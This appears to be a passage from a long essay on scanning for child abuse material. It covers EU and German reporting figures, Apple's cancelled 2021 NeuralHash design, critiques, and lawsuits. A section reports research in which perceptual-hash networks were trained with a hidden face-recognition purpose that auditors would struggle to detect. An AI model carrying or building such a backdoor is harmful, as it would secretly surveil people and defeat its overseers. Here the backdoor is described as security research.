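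A search for simulated suffering would have no list of known cases to match, so it would have the same problem as a classifier. But nobody could estimate the prevalence, which might be zero, and without a test for suffering, human reviewers couldn't identify the false flags.

### What the police receive

Even an accurate match may be useless to the police. The *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025), published by Germany's interior ministry, its federal police and its commissioner for child sexual abuse, counts 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. Only 106,353 of them (52%) concerned anything criminal under German law. A parliamentary paper from the Bundestag (2025) counts 89,336 reports of criminal content in 2023, almost exactly half of that year's total.

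The German news site netzpolitik.org obtained newer figures for *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026). Between January and May 2026 the BKA received about 91,000 reports, of which about 60% were criminally relevant. The site calls the other 40% false reports, but that isn't the software's error rate. A company may correctly recognise something that it must report in America but that is legal in Germany, and a report may come from a user's complaint rather than from scanning. The difference may not matter much to the person reported. In 2024 the German police received nearly 100,000 reports about people's files and messages in which they found no crime.

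The police also struggle with the reports that do describe crimes. The Stanford team found that officers often couldn't tell which ones to investigate first. Two reports may look the same even when one concerns a man who is abusing a child and the other leads nowhere. In Denmark, reports rose from 7,556 in 2022 to 10,918 in 2024, while the number of cases police opened fell from 2,474 to 2,097. In Britain, an official inspection found that referrals rose 66% between 2023 and 2024 and that police forces lacked the resources to handle them, according to The Independent's *Online child sexual abuse cases not being properly investigated by police* (2026). Police Professional's *Forces struggling to keep pace with rising online child sexual abuse* reports the inspectors' warning that children were waiting too long for protection. More scanning won't help those children unless somebody also pays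 for more investigators.

### Children whom the reports have helped to find

In 2025 NCMEC passed on more than 53,000 reports that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. More than 800 reports described an offender who had travelled to meet a child. Only about 5,700 reports came directly from victims, compared with 21.2 million from companies, so a police force that relied on children to come forward would miss nearly all of these reports.

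A coalition of 247 child-protection organisations makes a similar argument in Flash's *Ανησυχητικό «κενό» στην Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek news report. The coalition says platforms with detection technology submitted 99% of the images and videos that companies and the public reported in recent years, and that this work helps identify thousands of victims a year.

The Commission also concludes that voluntary reporting has helped identify a significant number of children, but it can't say how many. EU countries listed 22,473 identified children for 2024, and 19,344 of them were in Germany, whose figure includes cases with no connection to the internet. Austria counted only children whom police identified through NCMEC's reports, and found six from 18,276 reports in 2024. Sweden listed 118 children and Finland 1,045, though they counted in different ways.

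Comparing the number of Austria's reports with the six children in its statistics does not show that the system failed, because many reports concern the same few pictures, and the child in a picture often lives in a different country from the person who shared it. Lithuania told the Commission that most of its investigations involved unidentified children in material from abroad. A report from Vienna might therefore help to find a child in Manila who would never appear in Austria's statistics. The Commission also says that, given what abuse does to each child, it would be wrong to set a minimum number of rescues that would justify the law.

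Convictions are no easier to trace, since only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their figures covered just the convictions that followed from NCMEC's reports. Estonia had 4 in 2024. Sweden had 123 in 2022 and 14 in 2024, but it counts only final judgments, so the later figure may rise as courts finish their cases. These numbers are small compared with the volume of reports, but they show that scanning leads police to some offenders. They don't show how many of those offenders the police would have caught anyway.

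### When the legal basis disappeared

One way to find out what scanning contributes is to see what happens when it stops, and Europe has twice come close to running this experiment.

In December 2020, EU privacy rules that had covered telephone companies began to apply to webmail and messaging services, and scanning messages lost its clear legal basis. Facebook, which had been sending most of the reports, stopped scanning messages in the EU. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* says that reports concerning the EU fell by about 58% until the interim regulation restored the legal basis in 2021. Antena 3's *UE a lăsat să expire legea care permitea scanarea pentru abuzuri sexuale*, a Romanian summary of an article in The Guardian, gives the same figure for a period of 18 weeks. The drop shows that scanning produced a large share of the reports, but not how many investigations or chances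 to help children the police lost. Germany's total still rose from 55,635 reports in 2020 to 78,601 in 2021.

The interim regulation lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament declined to extend it. The BKA had warned of a drastic fall in reports. The monthly number it received from NCMEC fell 24% in two months, from 18,969 in March to 15,573 in April and 14,351 in May. Criminally relevant reports fell faster, by 36%, from 12,071 to 7,775. netzpolitik.org presents the 24% drop in total reports as proof that the law was unnecessary. The BKA said that the figures often vary a lot and that it couldn't yet establish a link with the end of the law. That conclusion seems right, given only two months of data from one country.

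Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would continue to scan voluntarily. According to netzpolitik.org, they relied on other laws or on their own terms of service. The BKA, however, thought European law now allowed them to report only what came to light in other ways, such as through users' complaints. So the second gap mostly tested whether large companies would stop scanning once their clear permission ran out. Their announcements are discouraging for anyone who hopes to limit a future power of inspection with an expiry date.

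Encryption may have had a bigger effect than the second gap. According to NCMEC figures published by the European Commission, reports from chat, messaging and email services concerning the EU fell 59%, from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024, while the interim regulation was in force. That drop was about as large as the overall fall in the first gap. NCMEC attributes the worldwide fall in reports that year partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse. Grooming reports concerning the EU rose from about 32,000 to 106,000, at least partly because American companies now had to file them.

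On 23 July 2026 the EU governments announced the return of the interim regulation, which will run until 3 April 2028. Scanning remains voluntary, and bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that a person must confirm a suspected case before the company sends it to the authorities. The new version doesn't apply to end-to-end encrypted messages. It also rules out client-side scanning of those messages, which the old version had allowed.

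## How Apple's 2021 photo-matching system worked

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known CSAM. The phone would do half the checking, whereas other companies ran the whole check on their servers. This was meant to keep Apple from seeing anybody's pictures unless an account held about 30 known abuse images. Apple dropped the plan after public objections, but by then it had published the design in enough detail for outsiders to study. Like Bostrom and Shulman's inspector, the design would search private data and reveal only the offenders, but it would use mathematics rather than forgetting.

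The check covered only photos bound for iCloud. In its *Security Threat Model Review*, Apple (2021) states that a phone with iCloud Photos switched off would compute no hashes and send nothing. Photos on iCloud weren't end-to-end encrypted at the time, so Apple could have scanned them on its servers. In Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, Eric Rescorla calls the choice to check photos on the phone puzzling and suggests that Apple may have been planning to add end-to-end encryption later, which would have ruled out a check on the server.

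### Turning a photo into a code

The phone first computes a perceptual hash of the picture using NeuralHash. A neural network represents the picture's main features as a set of numbers, and the program converts these into a string of ones and zeros, as *Apple’s CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021) explains. For example, a colour photo and its black-and-white copy get the same hash, according to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021).

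Caudill (2021) points out that PhotoDNA gives an altered copy of a photo a code similar to the original's, whereas NeuralHash gives it the same code. Apple's system depended on the codes being identical, because checking whether two encrypted codes are equal is much easier than measuring how close they are.

NeuralHash matches photos against a list of known images rather than classifying their content, so it would have missed all new material. It would also almost certainly not have flagged the medical photographs that lost Mark his Google account, since they weren't on any list. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, an assessment that Apple published, Forsyth (2021) called the rate of missed matches "moderate" but thought the system was nearly certain to catch anyone who tried to store many known images.

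### A list that the phone can't read

The phone needs the list of known codes, but if users could read it, collectors could find out which of their pictures were safe to upload. Apple therefore blinds each code by scrambling it with a number that only Apple has. It puts the blinded codes in a table and fills the empty places with random values that look the same. For each photo, the phone uses the photo's code to work out where to look in the table. It can't tell whether the value there belongs to that photo, belongs to a different picture or is random.

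The next step is private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries their secret lists share without revealing the rest. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which only Apple's server can detect a match.

Suppose Apple's secret number is 5. It multiplies each listed code by 5, so a listed code of 8 becomes 40 in the table. Apple also gives every phone the result of multiplying a public number by its secret. If the public number is 1, the result is 5. A phone now has a photo whose code is 8. It picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and makes two new numbers from them:

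- one to send to Apple: 2 × 8 + 3 × 1 = 19
- one to use as an encryption key: 2 × 40 + 3 × 5 = 95

The phone encrypts some information about the photo with the key 95 and sends the result with the number 19. Apple multiplies 19 by its secret and gets 95, so it can decrypt the information.

If the photo's code is 9 but the phone finds the same 40 in the table, the phone sends 2 × 9 + 3 × 1 = 21 and again uses 95 as the key. Apple multiplies 21 by 5 and gets 105, which is the wrong key. Apple can't work out the right key, because the phone would also have sent 21 if it had picked 1 and 12 instead of 2 and 3, and the key would then have been 1 × 40 + 12 × 5 = 100. The phone does the same calculation whether or not the photo matches, and Apple never sends back a result, so the owner doesn't find out whether it matched.

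With ordinary numbers, the owner could find Apple's secret by division. The real system uses points on an elliptic curve instead, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse multiplication on those. A large quantum computer probably could reverse it and expose the list. Educated Guesswork suspected that such a computer could also decrypt the information about every photo. Decentralized Thoughts, a research blog, argues that information about non-matching photos would stay secret if the encryption keys were long enough. The example supports this, since Apple couldn't choose between 95 and 100 even though it knew the secret.

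### The safety voucher

The phone uploads each photo with a "safety voucher", which contains the photo's code and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy. The phone encrypts both twice. The inner layer uses the same key for every photo in the account, and Apple doesn't have that key. The outer layer uses a different key for each photo, derived from the calculation above. The phone also puts one piece of the inner key inside the outer layer.

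Apple's server can remove the outer layer and collect the piece only if the photo matches, and even then it can't yet decrypt the picture.

Threshold secret sharing determines how many pieces the server needs. Suppose the inner key is 7 and the threshold is three. The phone hides the key in a polynomial as the number that stands alone, which is also how Bellare (2021), in *A Concrete-Security Analysis of the Apple PSI Protocol*, writes Apple's version:

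f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²

Each piece is a point on this curve. The first three are f(1) = 12, f(2) = 23 and f(3) = 40. Exactly one polynomial of this kind passes through three given points, so a server with all three pieces can calculate f(0), which is the key:

3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7

A server with only the first two pieces can't work out the key. The true curve passes through both pieces, but so do 5 + 5x + 2x², which would make the key 5, and 9 − x + 4x², which would make it 9. Every possible key has a curve that fits the two pieces, so they rule out none. The real system uses arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock, so that no key is more likely than another. Pinkas (2021), in *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, notes that this part is safe even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

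Apple didn't say in its overview how many matches it would require. It later gave an initial threshold of 30 in its threat-model review. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported the figure on 13 August, about a week after the announcement. An account had to exceed the threshold, which, taken literally, means the vouchers would open at the 31st match.

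Apple accepted that its threshold of 30 matches would miss people who stored only a few known images. That may be tolerable when many offenders keep large collections and police already have more reports than they can handle. A similar threshold would be hard to justify in a search for simulated suffering, because inspectors would not act until there were 30 victims.

### Hiding the number of matches

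Even if the server couldn't see the pictures, it could count how many vouchers had opened on the outside, and an account with a dozen matches would look suspicious. To hide the number of real matches, the phone replaces some real vouchers with dummies, which also open on the outside but contain a useless piece of the key.

Decentralized Thoughts gives the example of an account with 95 apparent matches, of which 25 are real and 70 are dummies. The server can't tell them apart, and 25 real pieces aren't enough to recover the key. Once there are enough real pieces, an error-correction technique separates them from the dummies.

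Below the threshold, Apple can't see what a user's photos show, but it can tell at once that most of them don't match. Its claim that its servers learn nothing about these photos is therefore true only of their content. The number of vouchers that open also sets an upper limit on the number of real matches. Educated Guesswork adds that if Apple knew how often phones sent dummies, it could estimate the number of matches for one user and calculate the overall rate among all users fairly precisely.

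### The second hash and the reviewer

When an account passes the threshold, Apple's server can decrypt only the low-resolution copies of the matching photos. It then compares these copies with the known images again, using a second perceptual hash independent of NeuralHash. This second check is meant to reject innocent pictures that somebody has altered to cause a match. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that the check would help only if Apple kept the second hash secret.

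Finally, an Apple employee looks at the copies and decides only whether they show child abuse, since Apple doesn't have the originals. If the copies do, Apple closes the account and reports it to NCMEC, and the user can appeal.

### Testing the claim of one in a trillion

Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. To reach this figure, Apple first compared 100 million innocent photos with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. To be cautious, it then assumed a higher error rate of one in a million and a photo library larger than any that existed. Apple describes the assumed error rate as a margin of two orders of magnitude, or 100 times, but it is only about 33 times the rate Apple measured.

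If each photo's chance of a false match is independent of the others, the risk is easy to calculate. Let λ be the expected number of false matches, which is the number of photos times the error rate. The probability of exactly k false matches is then very nearly

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

and the probability of a wrong flag is the sum of these values for every k from 30 upwards. For an account with 100,000 photos, the results are:

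| Error rate per photo | False matches expected | Chance of 30 or more | Accounts flagged in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1 | about 3 in 10^63 | none |
| One in 10,000 | 10 | about 2.5 in 10 million | about 250 |
| One in 5,000 | 20 | about 2% | about 22 million |

At Apple's assumed error rate, the chance of a wrong flag would stay below one in a trillion even for a library of 5.7 million photos. The other two rows would apply only if NeuralHash were thousands of times less accurate than it was in Apple's test. But they show how suddenly a threshold can stop working, since doubling the error rate from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000 makes a wrong flag almost 90,000 times as likely.

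The error rate could well differ between kinds of picture. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the test photos showed, and that NeuralHash might not treat all images alike. Apple separately tested about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography and found no false matches. A test of that size can't exclude an error rate of a few in a million, but even at that rate an account with 100,000 photos would have almost no chance of reaching 30 false matches.

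The assumption that false matches are independent is a bigger weakness, because people take many photos of the same scene. Suppose a father takes 30 nearly identical pictures of his toddler in a paddling pool, and NeuralHash gives them all the same code. If one of them falsely matches a listed image, so do the other 29. At Apple's assumed error rate, the chance that all 30 match is one in a million, a million times the risk that Apple advertised.

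Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicate pictures can share a code and count separately towards the threshold. They write that Apple deals with this outside the cryptographic protocol but don't explain how. Counting each code only once would solve most of the problem. Similar pictures with slightly different codes might still all match by mistake more often than the calculation assumes, and nobody can say how much more often without data from real photo libraries.

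Apple's figure also covers only accidental false matches. Researchers soon produced false matches on purpose, and Apple would have had to rely on the second hash and the reviewer to stop them. The reviewer would probably have caught most accidental ones too, but only by looking at an innocent person's photos.

### What the cryptographers proved

Bhowmick and colleagues proved that a phone's owner can learn nothing about Apple's list except its size, and that Apple, even if it cheats, can learn nothing about the owner's photos beyond what the protocol allows for the list it has sent out. Their proof compares the protocol with an imaginary one in which a trusted go-between takes both sides' data and hands over only the permitted answer. It shows that an attacker could not feasibly distinguish the two, provided that certain standard encryption methods are secure.

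Bellare used a different method to check a simpler version without the dummy vouchers. To show that the keys were long enough in practice, he also calculated limits on an attacker's chances of success. He cautioned that a security proof "does not cover everything that can go wrong in a real system". Pinkas checked the proofs and praised an "excellent balance between privacy and utility", and Forsyth knew of no approach that preserved privacy better. Apple published all three assessments, and Forsyth based his on material Apple had shown him. But critics largely accepted the mathematics and focused on how governments or Apple might use the system.

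Pinkas put the chance of a false match at about the chance of guessing an encryption key, but he meant the chance that the cryptography would match two different codes. If two different photos have the same code, the cryptography will correctly match them, and an innocent picture will count towards the threshold.

The proofs don't guarantee that the system will catch someone who tampers with the phone. Apple relied instead on its control over what software an iPhone can run. Owners of ordinary computers can change their software far more freely, so an inspector of private computation couldn't rely on the same control.

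### What could be on the list

No proof could show that the list contained only child abuse material. The protocol works the same way whatever the codes represent, and Educated Guesswork notes that Apple could have used it to find everyone with a copy of a particular digital artwork. Bhowmick and colleagues also accept that a dishonest company could secretly put extra codes where there should be random values. They leave this risk to safeguards outside the cryptography.

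Decentralized Thoughts suggests that an organisation such as NCMEC could certify the codes, and that Apple could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the rest of the table was random. This would prove that Apple had used NCMEC's list faithfully, but not that every picture behind the list showed abuse. Apple couldn't check that without the pictures.

Apple tried to solve this by using only codes that at least two child-safety organisations, in countries with different governments, had supplied independently. If a government forced its national organisation to add a photograph of a banned protest, Apple would discard the code unless a foreign organisation had listed the same photograph. If one had, the system would flag only accounts that passed the threshold, and the reviewer would see a protest and file no report. Apple promised to refuse any demand to add material other than child abuse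 images or to have its reviewers report it.

Apple also planned to include the same list in the operating system on every device worldwide. It would publish a cryptographic hash of the whole list, called a root hash, which owners could compare with the one on their own phones. Outside auditors could visit Apple to confirm that the list contained only codes the organisations agreed on.

Educated Guesswork found gaps in most of these safeguards. Two governments could agree to list each other's forbidden pictures. A worldwide list could contain entries meant for one country, and Apple could sort the matches by country on its servers. An owner who checked the root hash would have to trust the phone to display it correctly, and outsiders would struggle to examine the software because most of it isn't public. The safeguards would still have made it hard for a single government to change the list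 in secret, but they would offer little protection against several governments working together, or against one that could openly order Apple to change the rules.

The restriction to iCloud also depended on Apple's decisions. Craig Federighi, its head of software, called it a "really profound misunderstanding" to think that the system would search pictures elsewhere on the phone. Educated Guesswork replied that Apple could extend the system to those pictures without much difficulty. The reviewer needed only the low-resolution copy in the voucher, so the system could report a photo that its owner had never uploaded.

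## Why Apple withdrew the system, and what followed

Apple announced its photo-matching system on 5 August 2021 and paused it in September, less than a month later. Within days of the announcement, thousands of people had signed an open letter against it. On 19 August, more than 90 civil-society groups published another, warning that governments would press Apple to search for other material. *Apple details reasons to abandon CSAM-scanning tool, more controversy ensues* (Newman, 2023) attributes the pause to such warnings from digital-rights groups and researchers. Apple said it would use the coming months to collect advice and improve the design.

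Apple never released an improved version. In December 2022 it cancelled the plan and began offering end-to-end encryption for iCloud data. Apple cannot see the stored photos of customers who turn this on, and the British government later ordered it to provide access. Apple had planned such encryption before, but Reuters reported in 2020 that it had dropped the plan after the FBI complained, according to Newsmax's *W.Va. Sues Apple Over Child Sex Abuse Material Claims* (2026). Eric Rescorla suspected that Apple had designed the scan to prepare for end-to-end encryption, which it eventually introduced without the scan.

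When Apple cancelled the plan, it said, "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data" (MacRumors, *Apple Sued by West Virginia for Allegedly Allowing CSAM Distribution Through iCloud*, 2026). Encryption alone doesn't explain the decision, because it is optional and Apple could still scan the photos of customers who leave it off, as Google scans its own customers' photos.

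### What Apple told the Heat Initiative

Apple explained its decision more fully the following summer. On 30 August 2023 Sarah Gardner, head of a new child-safety group called the Heat Initiative, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. She had worked for at least ten years at Thorn, the charity that builds detection software. She asked Apple to detect, report and remove abuse images in iCloud, as it had once intended, and to give users a good way to report them. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied the next day.

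Neuenschwander's letter for Apple (2023) described the system as "not practically possible to implement" without endangering users' security and privacy. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would give data thieves something new to exploit, when data breaches had already more than tripled in eight years. He also feared "a slippery slope of unintended consequences". A company that searched for one kind of content might face demands to search for others, such as political or religious material, and a tool designed for one government might have to serve other governments too. He added that scanning on other platforms had already caught innocent parents who shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

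Commentators in *Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning* (2023) pointed out that Apple was now repeating what its critics had told it in 2021. One of them, Nick Heer, recalled that Apple had said at the time that it would refuse demands for wider surveillance.

Some of Apple's reasons fit the cancelled system poorly. A system that matched only known images would have been unlikely to flag innocent parents like Mark. The worry about thieves applies at least as much to the photos Apple can read on its own servers, which still include those of customers who don't turn on the encryption. The slippery slope objection, which critics had pressed hardest, does apply to the 2021 design. Apple also advertises its phones as private, so it had a commercial reason to listen to its critics.

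### Where the private part of a person's life begins

Abelson and colleagues published the most thorough case against client-side scanning in October 2021, six weeks after the pause. They credit Apple with using some of the best people in the field but conclude that it still didn't produce a secure, trustworthy and effective design.

Abelson and colleagues first object to moving the search from the company's server to the customer's phone. Customers choose to put files on a server, but software on the phone can also examine files that would never have left it. They call this bulk surveillance because it searches whole populations without a warrant or any suspicion. They want the law to treat it like wiretapping, so that a country that bans bulk interception would also have to ban scanning phones this way.

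They judge whether a space is private by what it is for. A blog is public even if its author runs it from a computer at home, while an encrypted messenger is private even though the messages pass through a company's servers. A file server in someone's house is as private as their laptop. Cloud storage is less clear, and they treat it as private if it is meant for private use.

On this test, a person's photo backup is probably private wherever it is stored, and scanning it on Apple's server would intrude much as scanning it on the phone would. But on the server Apple can search only what customers upload, whereas software on the phone could go on to search everything else there. A home computer running its owner's programs is clearly private.

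Defenders of scanning can argue that an innocent person loses very little when software checks her photos and tells nobody about them. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the drug test in *Jacobsen*. Abelson and colleagues reply that antivirus software searches a person's files for her benefit, whereas a scan for abuse images works against her. Better cryptography can reduce what the search reveals to others, but it doesn't settle whether people should have to accept the search.

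Two British officials were more optimistic. Ian Levy was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson held a similar post for codebreaking at its parent agency, GCHQ. In *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), they considered different kinds of online abuse separately and found no reason why client-side scanning couldn't be done safely in many cases. They complained that people discussed the subject in generalities, and insisted that "details matter". The complaint is fair, because matching known pictures carries different risks from reading a child's messages for signs of grooming.

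But Levy and Robinson said they weren't offering a legal or privacy analysis, or a full security analysis, of any particular solution. So they gave reasons to keep looking for a safe design, but didn't show that anyone had found one. Abelson and colleagues had already examined the most carefully developed candidate and rejected it.

Campaigners for survivors also appeal to privacy, but to that of the children in the pictures. Gardner argued that detecting and removing the images respects survivors' privacy, which their abusers had already violated. Decades after the abuse, a survivor may know that strangers are still looking at pictures of it. Opponents of scanning find this argument hard to answer, because leaving everyone's storage unsearched leaves those pictures in place.

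Scanning only some people's devices might be a compromise. Abelson and colleagues contrast scanning everyone's devices with installing the software secretly on suspects' devices or, by court order, on those of former offenders. Targeted scanning would respect the usual rule that the police need grounds for a search, but it would miss offenders the police don't know about.

### Who could change the list

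The second objection is that users can't read the list of what the software looks for, so somebody could change it unnoticed. Abelson and colleagues think foreign governments would have an enormous incentive to infiltrate the organisations that compile the list, bribe or threaten their staff, or break into their computers. Everyone whose phone used the list would depend on those organisations being honest and competent.

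They cite cases in which people lost their security because they trusted a supplier. American and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to other governments for decades. French and Dutch police took over EncroChat, a messaging service popular with drug dealers, by sending out a doctored version of the app from its update server.

The EncroChat case also suggests a reply, because the police needed no scanning system on the phones. They could use the update mechanism instead. Apple could likewise send every iPhone an update that searched it, even if Apple had never built a photo-matching system. But an existing system would make such a search easier and quicker, and Apple would find it harder to tell a government that the job was impossible.

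Apple's answer was to use only codes supplied by child-safety organisations under at least two governments. In 2023 Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer at Princeton went further, proposing cryptographic methods that would let the public check some of a company's promises. Kulshrestha and Mayer had built a system similar to Apple's and had publicly warned in 2021 that the technology was dangerous.

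Their first method proves that particular outside groups have approved the whole list, without revealing it. If the groups included a civil-liberties organisation as well as child-protection bodies, a government would have to deceive or pressure all of them. The second proves that a particular lawful picture isn't on the list, so a protest group could check that nobody was searching for its poster. This works only for pictures that somebody thinks to ask about. The third guarantees that the company will eventually notify users whose innocent pictures it has flagged. Those users could at least complain, whereas under Apple's design they wouldn't have known that a picture had matched.

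These methods would make secret changes much harder. They wouldn't help against a government that changed the list openly and by law, and Scheffler and her colleagues acknowledged that technology alone couldn't fully solve the problem of trust. The methods also mostly concern the list, although the software that computes the hashes can be rigged too.

### A hash function with a second job

A perceptual hash such as NeuralHash is a trained neural network with many adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell everything the network has learned by reading those numbers. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023), Jain, Creţu and colleagues tested whether a supplier could train such a network to recognise one person's face while it still appeared only to find copies of known images.

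Jain and colleagues imagined an attacker who supplies the hash function to messaging companies, perhaps under a government mandate, and receives the pictures that the system flags. The attacker has photographs of the target and can add a few entries to the list. They trained ten ordinary networks for comparison and ten with the hidden second purpose, each aimed at a different person. They drew the targets from a collection of about 2.4 million photographs of 8,514 people, and tested the networks on photographs that hadn't been used in training.

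| Median result | Ordinary networks | Networks with a hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copies of listed images found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Share of those matches that were correct | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photos of the target flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photos of other people matched to reference photos of them | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The altered networks did the advertised job as well as the ordinary ones. They were not general face-recognition systems, but they found about two thirds of the new photographs of their targets, though the rate varied considerably between targets. Adding one entry to the list was enough to make this second function work, and the picture behind that entry would look to an auditor like any other illegal image.

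The scheme did not increase false alarms, which might have exposed it. In a simulation of a complete scanning system, the altered networks wrongly flagged about 2,774 of every million innocent pictures, and the ordinary ones about 2,873. Jain and colleagues don't claim that the scheme is undetectable. An auditor who tested photographs of the target would notice that the system kept flagging them, but would first need to guess whom the attacker was looking for.

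Both kinds of network made far more mistakes than Apple reported for NeuralHash, so neither was ready to be a product. Jain and colleagues found that the hidden function still worked at stricter matching thresholds, which suggests that it didn't depend on a loose one.

The trick would have been difficult to use in Apple's system. At a recognition rate of 67%, an account would need about 46 photographs of the target to produce 31 matches, though a partner's or parent's account might well have that many. Apple's server would then compare the matched photographs with the listed images using a second, independent hash, and an ordinary portrait should fail that check. If one passed, an Apple employee would see a face and no abuse. The attacker would therefore need Apple's cooperation or control over several parts of the system. The danger is greater where one authority both supplies the software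 and receives the flagged pictures.

The experiment also shows a limit of the verifiable lists, because outside groups could honestly approve every image and the system would still search for a dissident. One remedy would be for independent experts to train their own copy of the network on public photographs, using a published method, and compare it with the one on people's phones. This would be laborious, but nobody would have to work out how the network operates internally.

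A hidden purpose would be even harder to find in Bostrom and Shulman's AI inspector, a far more complex program with access to the whole computer.

### When a government openly asks for more

The third objection is function creep, which doesn't depend on anybody cheating. Abelson and colleagues expect that once phones can scan for abuse images, courts will order scans for intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners will sue for scans of their own. They also note that NCMEC's work covers missing children, so they wouldn't be surprised by pressure to add face recognition. Each extension has some merit, which would make it hard to stop at any one of them.

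As evidence, Abelson and colleagues cite governments that were already interested in other material. The European Union had been pushing for client-side scanning since July 2020 and was concerned with terrorism as well as child abuse. Britain was planning to make platforms block some speech that would be legal face to face. Australian police had raided journalists for publishing images of war crimes. They say all three already had laws that could force companies to use existing scanning tools to search for something else. In more repressive countries, they expect the targets to include gay and transgender people, activists and the rulers' political rivals.

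These examples show that governments want wider searches and often have the power to demand them. They are weaker evidence of how often governments succeed. In July 2026, for example, European lawmakers excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from the renewed interim regulation. The argument for function creep is a good reason to expect continual pressure for wider searches, but whether governments get them seems to depend on courts, elections and how many people object.

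Better engineering can do little about this, because a legislature could have required Apple to extend any system it designed. Apple's 2021 promise to refuse such demands would have held only where the law allowed it to refuse. A company that hasn't built the system can at least say truthfully that it has nothing to extend, and Neuenschwander's letter suggests that Apple came to see this as the safer position.

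### Warnings that stay on the phone

In December 2021 Apple released Communication Safety, which it had announced with the photo-matching system. It uses a classifier on a child's phone to look for nudity in pictures the child receives or tries to send. If it finds any, it blurs the picture, warns the child and suggests places to get help. Neither Apple nor the police see the picture or learn about the warning.

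Apple had planned to alert parents when a child under 13 went ahead and viewed or sent such a picture, but it dropped the alerts before the release. The groups that signed the open letter of 19 August had warned that the alerts could endanger children whose parents were abusive, or hostile to gay children.

By 2023 Apple had turned the feature on by default for all child accounts, extended it to videos and to other ways of sharing, and let other companies build it into their apps. Adults can turn on a similar warning for themselves. The feature now also covers live FaceTime calls, according to Apple's statement in Newsmax.

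A mistake does much less harm here than it did to Mark. If the classifier wrongly blurs a holiday photograph, the child can tap past the warning, and no police investigation follows. Apple can therefore tolerate an error rate that would be disastrous in a system that reported people. The feature can also react to new pictures, and it may interrupt grooming before a child sends anything.

However, it does nothing about adults who collect and exchange abuse images, gives the police no leads, and removes no old pictures of survivors from iCloud. Gardner was asking for a system to catch offenders, which Apple had replaced with one that helps children protect themselves.

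The same approach could work for private computation if anyone ever finds credible signs of suffering in programs. A computer could warn its owner that a program showed such signs and let her decide what to do. This might prevent much careless cruelty with little loss of privacy, but it wouldn't stop an owner who was making the program suffer on purpose.

### The survivors' class action

In December 2024 two survivors, using the names Amy and Jessica, sued Apple in a federal court in California on behalf of a class of 2,680 people. They said that people were still storing and sharing pictures of their childhood abuse on iCloud, and that Apple knew this but chose not to use widely available tools to find such pictures. The Straits Times' *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud* reports that they put the damages at up to $32.8 billion, while earlier coverage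 gave $1.2 billion.

The cancelled system helped their case, at least in public. Apple could not call scanning impractical as easily as a company that had never tried it, because it had announced a working design and commissioned experts to praise it. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026) calls the episode an "unforced error" that was bound to bring pressure from governments and victims, since Apple had shown that it was willing to go further.

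On 13 July 2026 Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case and barred the plaintiffs from filing it again. She relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users publish. The plaintiffs had tried to avoid it by calling the lack of scanning a defect in Apple's product. She answered that a tool for detecting abuse images has to review what users store, and that whether to review it is a publisher's decision. Whether Apple knew in general that people used iCloud for such pictures made no difference to her ruling.

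In an earlier case against Twitter, the court had allowed claims about a faulty system for reporting abuse, because Twitter could have repaired it without monitoring anybody's posts. Wise held that this exception didn't help Amy and Jessica, because their complaint was about scanning. Gardner's other request, for a better way to report abuse images to Apple, might therefore be easier to pursue in court than her request for detection.

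Wise was plainly unhappy with the result. She wrote that the children in the pictures "deserve better" and that lawmakers, but not her court, could fix the problem. According to the blog, she treated encryption almost as an afterthought, though it was central to Apple's decision, and forced scanning would make everyone's files less safe. A law requiring scanning would also face the constitutional difficulty that has kept American scanning voluntary.

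The plaintiffs' lawyers said they were considering an appeal. Other plaintiffs have had more success with arguments about design. *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (Maruf and Duffy, 2026) mentions two cases earlier in 2026 that got past Section 230, including one in New Mexico in which Meta has to pay $375 million.

### West Virginia's case

West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, sued Apple in a state court on 19 February 2026 under consumer-protection law. He calls it the first such case by a government agency, and he wants damages and an order requiring Apple to detect abuse images. He quotes a 2020 message in which Apple's anti-fraud chief called the company's service "the greatest platform for distributing child porn". The state considers NeuralHash inferior to PhotoDNA and easy to evade, so it isn't simply asking Apple to revive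 the old plan.

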